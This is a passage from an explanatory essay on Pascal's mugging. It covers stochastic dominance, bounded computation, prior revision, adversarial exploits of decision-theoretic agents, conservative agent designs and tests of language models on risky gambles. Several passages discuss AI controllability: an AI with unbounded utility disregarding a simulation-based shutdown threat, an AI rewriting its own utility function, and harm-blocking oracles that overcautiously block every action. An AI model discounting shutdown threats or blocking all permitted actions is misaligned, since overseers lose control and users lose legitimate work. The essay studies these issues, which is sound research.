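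The protection against bad sequences of choices is also incomplete. It works only while the reasoner keeps its intentions, and permissivism doesn't forbid changing them. A reasoner that changes its mind after the 999,999th trade can still end up with a million years instead of a million and one.

The view is even less useful to an ideal reasoner with a complexity prior and unbounded, computable utility. It allows maximising expected value until an infinite or undefined expectation appears. This helps a person, who may never face such an expectation, but by de Blanc's theorem this reasoner faces one in its first choice.

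### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Nobody knows how much value the world contains apart from what they can affect, and how much freedom permissivism leaves in practice also depends on this background uncertainty. Tarsney (2018) showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that with enough of it, stochastic dominance alone supports much of what expected value recommends.

This reasoning is the same as in Wilkinson's argument from an uncertain past, but it also shows roughly how large the probabilities must be. Suppose you can either save one life for sure or take a small chance, p, of an enormous prize, and your uncertainty about the background value is spread over a range of S lives. Saving the one life raises the chance of reaching any given level of total value by at most about 1/S. For a level near the middle of the range, the long shot raises that chance by about p/2, because the background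 falls short of that level about half the time. So once p is somewhat above 1/S, the long shot can stochastically dominate the sure life. For a sure good of s lives, the threshold is roughly s/S.

The argument has several assumptions:

- Value is impartial and additive, so lives in the distant past or in other galaxies count as much as ours, and the total is their sum.
- The reasoner judges total value, not just the difference it makes, and its uncertainty about the background is independent of whether the gamble succeeds.
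- The background distribution has heavy tails. With a bell curve, the sure life would do more to help the world past some extremely low levels, so neither option would dominate.
- The prize is much larger than S, and the long shot has the higher expected value.

A cautious value for S comes from life on Earth so far. About 10^11 humans have lived, and estimates of that number are uncertain by billions. Far more other vertebrates have lived, and nobody knows whether their lives were good on average. If a typical vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human, S is plausibly 10^14 human lives or more. Dominance can then favour a gamble with an enormous payoff over saving one life for certain, down to a probability of about 10^−14. Counting only humans would raise this limit to about 10^−9.

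The next table uses S = 10^14 and assumes that a health charity can save a life for $3,500. In the cautious estimate, spending $250 billion cuts a 0.1% extinction risk by a hundredth of its size. In the optimistic estimate, spending $100 billion cuts the total risk by one percentage point. Both estimates assume only a 1% chance that survival leads to a vast future.

| Long shot | Sure good given up, in lives | Chance of success | Rough threshold |
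|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 against extinction, cautious estimate | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−15 | 10^−14 |
| $3,500 against extinction, optimistic estimate | 1 | 3.5 × 10^−12 | 10^−14 |
| The pint for Balfour's mugger | 0.0005 | 10^−15 | 5 × 10^−18 |
| $5 for a mugger with a credence of 10^−30 | 0.0014 | 10^−30 | 1.4 × 10^−17 |

Dominance favours the second and third long shots but not the first or fourth. The cautious estimate is about a seventh of the threshold, but someone who gave even a 1% credence to the optimistic one would be above it. So a person can reject fanaticism, adopt a bounded utility function, and still have to spend money on reducing extinction risk, and perhaps on a pint for Balfour's mugger. Yudkowsky's mugger falls below the threshold, where no prize is large enough for the long shot to dominate, so raising the number of victims from 10^100 to 3↑↑↑↑3 adds nothing to the argument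 from dominance.

The threshold also leaves people some freedom in daily life. You might be carrying, without symptoms, a new disease that could end humanity. Maximizing expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment whenever you go out. The chance that this would save the world is probably so small, compared with the burden on you, that dominance doesn't require it.

Tarsney originally proposed replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, so that one option is rationally better than another only if it stochastically dominates the other. In *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), Sempere calls this absurd because it leaves choices undefined when neither option dominates. Without background uncertainty, for example, a 99% chance of saving a million people doesn't dominate saving one person for sure, since the gamble may save nobody. Sempere would keep expected value and use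 dominance as a backup when expected values fail. That seems a better use of dominance, since an ideal reasoner can still reject a dominated option when the expected value sums don't converge.

The assumption about total value is disputable. A donor who cares only about the difference a donation makes has no background value to add, so the threshold disappears. However, such a donor will sometimes choose a dominated option.

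## What a reasoner with limited computation can do

Expected utility, tail discounting and stochastic dominance all require a reasoner to compare its acts across every hypothesis it has. An ideal reasoner can do this by definition, but people and machines have to stop before they have considered every hypothesis, and where they stop can determine whether they pay the mugger.

### The cost of checking everything

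There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take 40 billion years to run each of them for a million steps. That is about three times the age of the universe, and the time doubles with each bit added to the program length.

AIXI has to consider programs of every length, so no computer can run it. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, which searches through decision-making programs rather than models of the world. In each cycle it runs every such program of up to l bits for t steps and acts on the best output. If any program within these limits would act intelligently, the agent does at least as well. Choosing the best output is difficult because a program may overestimate the value of its own plan, so the agent relies on formal proofs that rule out this error. Each cycle takes time of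 the order of t × 2^l. If l is 20,000, about the number of bits in a page of code, 2^l has more than 6,000 digits.

### When it is safe to stop early

Suppose a reasoner examines some hypotheses and ignores the rest. Let E(a) be what the examined hypotheses contribute to the expected utility of act a, and I(a) what the ignored ones contribute. Suppose also that the ignored hypotheses have total probability ε whichever act the reasoner chooses, and that the best and worst outcomes differ in utility by M. Then I(a) can differ between two acts by at most εM. The difference reaches εM when one act brings the best outcome under every ignored hypothesis and the other brings the worst.

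The reasoner picks the act a with the highest E(a). If some other act b is really the best, the reasoner loses

[E(b) − E(a)] + [I(b) − I(a)] ≤ 0 + εM

because E(b) can't be higher than E(a). Ignoring the remaining hypotheses therefore costs at most εM. If a leads every rival by more than εM among the examined hypotheses, ignoring the others doesn't affect the choice at all.

On the mirror-image utility curve, which runs from −1 to 1, M is 2 and the mugger's five dollars are worth about 0.001/k. To guarantee that it loses no more than that, a reasoner needs 2ε to be at most 0.001/k. The number of programs it must examine depends on its prior. Suppose it gives all the l-bit programs together a weight of 2^−l, so that each gets 4^−l. This prior penalizes long programs more than a standard complexity prior does, and it gives programs longer than l bits a total weight of exactly 2^−l. The last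 column of the table assumes the same computer as before, with a million steps for each program.

| k, in lives | Probability it may ignore | Longest programs to check | Number of programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 5 × 10^−14 | 45 bits | 7 × 10^13 | 70 seconds |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^−20 | 65 bits | 7 × 10^19 | 2.3 years |
| 10^80 | 5 × 10^−84 | 277 bits | 5 × 10^83 | about 10^64 years |

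A low bound on utility saves computation and limits the mugger's influence. But the harsher prior doubles Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error of the reasoner's forecasts. The times also depend on every program finishing within a million steps. The reasoner has to count unfinished programs as ignored, and has no general way to work out how long to wait for them.

Evidence can make the ignored hypotheses more probable. If the prior gave the reasoner's evidence a probability of q, hypotheses that began with a total probability of ε can end up with as much as ε/q. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, q is about 10^−30 or less, so even if the reasoner ignored only a billionth of the prior, the ignored hypotheses are no longer guaranteed to be improbable.

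The danger comes from long programs that list those exact 100 results and then predict a vast reward for paying a mugger. Under a standard complexity prior, such a program starts with a weight of at most about 2^−100. But it gives the results a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them a probability of 2^−100, and this advantage cancels the program's low starting weight. The reasoner therefore has to check longer programs as its evidence grows.

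With unbounded utility there is no M, so the guarantee no longer holds. A reasoner that ignores hypotheses with a total probability of 10^−100 may have ignored one with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake. Its shortened calculation still gives a finite answer, but adding a few more hypotheses could reverse that answer, and adding a few more could reverse it again. In effect, the reasoner discounts small probabilities, using a threshold that depends on the speed of its computer.

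### Why the remaining probability shrinks so slowly

A standard complexity prior makes it much harder to get ε down to a safe level. Suppose the instruction "read the next googol bits and print them" takes 100 bits. Any googol bits can follow it, and each resulting program has a minute weight, but together they have a weight of 2^−100, the chance that coin flips would spell out the instruction. A reasoner that had checked every program of up to a googol bits would therefore still be ignoring a probability of about 10^−30. If an instruction to read 3↑↑↑3 bits takes 200 bits, then programs longer than 3↑↑↑3 bits still have a total weight of about 10^−60.

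The same idea shows that the remaining probability shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. If f is a computable function that falls steadily to zero, the probability beyond l bits is more than f(l) for some l.

1. For each whole number j, a program can find the first length n(j) at which f is below 2^−j.
2. The instruction "find n(j), then read that many more bits and print them" needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log j bits to specify j.
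3. Programs longer than n(j) therefore have a combined weight of at least some constant divided by j².
4. But 2^−j shrinks much faster than 1/j², so the claim fails for every large enough j.

A reasoner could treat all the googol-bit programs in this example as a group, since they all just print bits, but no general method can find every such group. The reasoner could also choose a simpler prior whose forecasts are computable. But then a program can generate a sequence that goes against every forecast, so the reasoner can't stay open-minded about some computable worlds.

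Philosophers disagree about whether that is a failing. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild describes a debate between Jennifer Carr, who defends standards for ideal believers, and David Thorstad, who thinks that what is rational depends on a thinker's abilities and the effort of using them. Lopez-Wild takes the middle position that real agents have no duty to follow a rule if no computable agent can follow it. By this standard, nobody has a duty to use Solomonoff's prior exactly.

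Lopez-Wild also rules out one way to escape the mugger. A reasoner might spread its credence evenly over all whole numbers of victims, so that each number has probability zero although one of them is certain to be right. This is possible if probabilities have to add up only for finitely many alternatives at a time. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can calculate credences that add up for finitely many alternatives but not for infinitely many.

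### Choosing which possibilities to imagine

People think of a few things that might happen rather than working through lists of programs, and their decision depends on which possibilities come to mind. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* calculates which possibilities a mind should imagine when it has time for only a few.

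Suppose that riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one in a million chance of a disaster with a utility of −10^9, and that everything else about the ride changes utility by at most 1 unit. The expected loss is about 1,000 units. A rider who imagines n possible outcomes, each drawn according to its true probability, will miss the disaster every time with probability (1 − 10^−6)^n. The rider would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of it. Even for Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, someone who decided this way would need to imagine 51 games to refuse 99.99% of the time.

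A statistical method called importance sampling does much better. The mind draws outcomes with probabilities q that differ from their real probabilities p, and corrects for this by multiplying the weight of each outcome by p/q. With many samples, the most accurate choice is to make q proportional to

p × |utility − expected utility|

This is about 10^−6 × 10^9 = 1,000 for the disaster and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 for a safe ride. The rider should therefore imagine the disaster half the time, but give each imagined disaster a weight of only two millionths. The chance that ten imagined rides include no disaster is then 1 in 1,024.

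The formula requires the expected utility, which the rider is trying to find. Lieder and his co-authors suggest that the brain approximates it by storing a memory more strongly the further its utility is from a reference point based on past experience. A gambler's single $1,000 win may then come to mind about as easily as 1,345 losses of $1. This would help explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen.

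Experimental results are more mixed. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learned from experience chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, but less so when the events were also extreme. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, people sampling from skewed distributions drew too many rare outcomes, and their estimates improved when they could draw more samples.

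If utility is bounded, this method supports thinking about the mugger more often than his credibility warrants, provided the reasoner then reduces the weight of his threat to correct for this. Someone who imagines the threat half the time and forgets the correction will pay him. With unbounded utility and a complexity prior, the expected utility doesn't exist, so the formula gives no answer.

The correction also fails when the mugger supplies the hypotheses. To calculate p/q, the reasoner must know how likely each hypothesis was to come up, but it doesn't know how the mugger chose his story. The mugger will also never mention a being that rewards people for refusing, so that hypothesis has a q of zero, and reweighting can't add it to the sample. To get a fair sample, the reasoner has to think of some hypotheses itself.

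### Revising a prior that looks wrong

Yudkowsky would pay if he saw a tear in the sky, but not if he only imagined one. *Pascal's Muggle* defends this with an example from mathematics. Suppose you accept certain axioms but can't see whether theorem X follows from them, so you give X a probability of 50%. Someone then shows you lemma Y, which clearly seems to follow from the axioms and also implies X. You now give 90% to X and Y together, which is more than you gave to X alone before. You couldn't coherently hold both probabilities at once, but you would now give X alone 91%, because you have learned something about what your axioms imply.

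Yudkowsky treats a tiny prior as the result of a calculation that might be wrong. If a claim has a prior of 10^−100 and the evidence favours it by 10^10 to 1, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of about 10^−90. Instead of accepting that figure, he would check whether the evidence is weaker than it seems and whether the prior was too low. He says an agent with a well-calibrated prior shouldn't meet evidence that strong for a false claim until it is ten billion days (about 27 million years) old.

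The charge of incoherence is still serious. Suppose the reasoner assigns a probability of 10^−20 to the sky tearing open, and expects that if it did, he would assign a probability of 1/2 to the mugger being honest. His current probability that the mugger is honest should then be at least 5 × 10^−21, yet he acts as though it were about 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

A bookmaker could exploit the difference. Yudkowsky should be willing today to sell a ticket for one cent, agreeing to pay the holder a dollar if the mugger is honest and to refund the cent if the sky doesn't tear. If the sky does tear, he should be willing to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. He therefore loses 49 cents if the sky tears and breaks even if it doesn't.

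The lemma example only partly answers this charge. A mathematician doesn't know which lemma will turn up, while Yudkowsky can already describe the evidence that would change his mind. If he can foresee the revision, it is hard to see why he shouldn't make it now. He could allow for a one in a million chance that the correct prior is one in a million. But his average credence would then be at least 10^−12, and the mugger could easily name a number large enough to make paying worthwhile. His policy protects him only because he refuses to average over his own possible mistakes. Distrusting the calculation in this way may be wise for a person who can't check it, but it doesn't show that the prior is right.

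In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a more exact theory of this kind of learning. It treats probabilities as market prices for statements, including unproved theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program can meet this condition, and its prices can change through calculation alone. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a limited reasoner may revise its prior. But traders would profit from any change they could reliably foresee, so in the long run the prices must already reflect such changes. The theory gives no guarantee about any one price on a given day, such as the price of the mugger's story when he asks for the money.

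Yudkowsky suggests building the same kind of revision into an AI, together with leverage and complexity penalties. He admits the proposal is underspecified and calls the problem "wide-open". The AI would need a rule for when evidence was strong enough to revise its prior, and a mugger who knew the rule could try to fake that evidence.

### Agents that anyone can exploit

A mugger could do more damage to a machine than to a person, because the machine may act on its calculation whatever the result. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have lasting weaknesses of this sort, which would rarely matter in ordinary use but which an adversary could exploit. His examples include an agent that values each dollar equally and gives up its St Petersburg winnings, plus a fee, whenever someone offers it another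 game.

In another of Casper's games, the expectation at every step is finite. The agent starts with $2 and can stop or toss a coin. In one version, heads triples its money and tails loses everything. Each toss raises its expected winnings by half, so it always tosses again. After ten heads in a row it has $118,098, which it also risks. It is practically certain to end with nothing. An agent with bounded utility would eventually stop.

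Unbounded utility could also make a system harder to control. Casper suggests that an AI might behave well if it thought it was probably in a simulation whose creators would switch it off for misbehaving. But if its utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips it makes, even a small chance that it is in the real world may outweigh this threat, because it could make so many more paperclips there. The threat is more effective if the AI's utility function has an upper limit.

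One defence is a fixed policy of refusal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that worries about threats to kill people or destroy paperclips. It rewrites its utility function so that giving in to blackmail has an enormous disutility, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. This makes sense only if the AI expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe, since a policy they don't know about can't deter them. Others may also doubt the AI's commitment because it could rewrite itself again.

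Assigning a large finite disutility to giving in doesn't protect an AI from Pascal's mugging. If the disutility is 10^100 units, the mugger can threaten something worse. Avoiding that disutility is also an enormous payoff, so the AI might devote all its resources to removing a 10^−30 chance that it will one day give in. A strict rule against paying blackmailers avoids both problems, because the AI would not weigh the rule against anything else. But the rule needs a definition of blackmail, and it wouldn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward.

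### Agents that plan for the worst

Other designs limit which hypotheses an agent considers and then make it cautious about those. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects models of the world, from most to least probable, until their total credence exceeds a chosen share, β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

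Suppose an agent has four models and must choose between two acts:

| Model | Credence | Reward from act A | Reward from act B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.9 | 0 |

If β is 95%, the agent considers models 1 to 3. The worst result of A is 0.1 and the worst result of B is 0.5, so the agent chooses B, although A has the higher expected reward. If β is 98%, the agent must also consider model 4, which lowers the worst result of B to 0, so it chooses A. A model's credence determines only whether the agent considers it, so once both are included, the 3% model counts as much as the 60% one.

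The agent can also treat equally probable models differently. If it has 1,000 models with a credence of 0.1% each and β is 95%, it considers 951 of them and ignores the other 49. The ranking breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent has no reason to ignore those 49 rather than any others.

An agent this cautious would hardly ever try anything new, so it can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose for it. It is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than its own worst-case plan, and it always asks when that plan could earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking approaches zero. If β is high enough, the agent will also very probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models and that rewards lie between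 0 and 1. In general, no computer could carry out the agent's calculation in a reasonable time.

The mugger can't influence this agent by naming a larger number, because no reward can fall below 0. He needs enough evidence to get his story into the agent's set of models. If he has it, a credible threat of no reward makes every disobedient plan worthless in the worst case, much as hell does for Leike and Hutter's agent, and this agent then relies mainly on its mentor for protection.

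In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to block dangerous actions. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule the member who is right, but if the committee accepts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it will never underestimate the danger.

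Since members can't all be equally credible, the method ranks theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any theory it keeps makes harm too likely. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will always stay in the set, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

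α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10^−8. At that level, up to about 70 million theories could qualify when the leading theory has a probability of one half. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to specify, α must be below about 10^−303. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they don't know how low to set α. If α is low enough to include an improbable true theory, it may also let in many false theories that are just as improbable, and any one of them can block an action.

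In a simulation of this trade-off, an agent chose among ten slot machines whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 possible formulas, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion. With α close to 0, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the method blocked few actions. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005.

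This method treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so a threat to 3↑↑↑3 people counts no more than a threat to one. But if α is low enough to admit both the theory that the mugger will kill if the agent refuses and the theory that he will kill if it pays, the method would block both choices. In the simulation, a run ended if no action was allowed, but an agent facing a mugger can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing amounts to refusing. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit such overcaution as an open question.

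### What language models do

There seems to be no published test of language models on Pascal's mugging itself, but some studies have tested them on related gambles. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. At one setting that allowed some randomness in the answers, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. With no randomness, 25 did, and the median was $20.

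When the experimenters limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the models at the first setting bid its expected value of $21. At least 12 of them must therefore have bid $21 for the shortened game but no more than $10 for the full one, which violates dominance because the full game never pays less. So although low bids for the full game look like human caution, they aren't good evidence that a model has bounded utility or ignores small probabilities. The models may have learned that people give small numbers as answers to this puzzle. Telling them to imagine they were human left most of their response patterns unchanged.

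*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' risky choices generally fit expected utility theory, but that the models distort probabilities in ways that favour the options most likely to succeed. A model that does this would probably refuse the mugger, but it might also ignore some small risks that matter.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether six small models keep their beliefs separate from the stakes. They first asked each model how likely an event was, such as a student dropping out. They then gave it the same facts with the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act. To minimise the expected cost, a model should act if the probability is at least

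cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

The models often changed their probabilities once they saw how bad each kind of error would be, and often acted against the probabilities they had just stated. Training on worked examples made them much more consistent, and the improvement often carried over to subjects and wordings not included in the training. At the most extreme ratio tested, failing to act was 10 times as bad as acting needlessly, so a model should act at any probability above about 9%. If failing to act were 10^30 times as bad, the same formula would put the threshold at about 10^−30.
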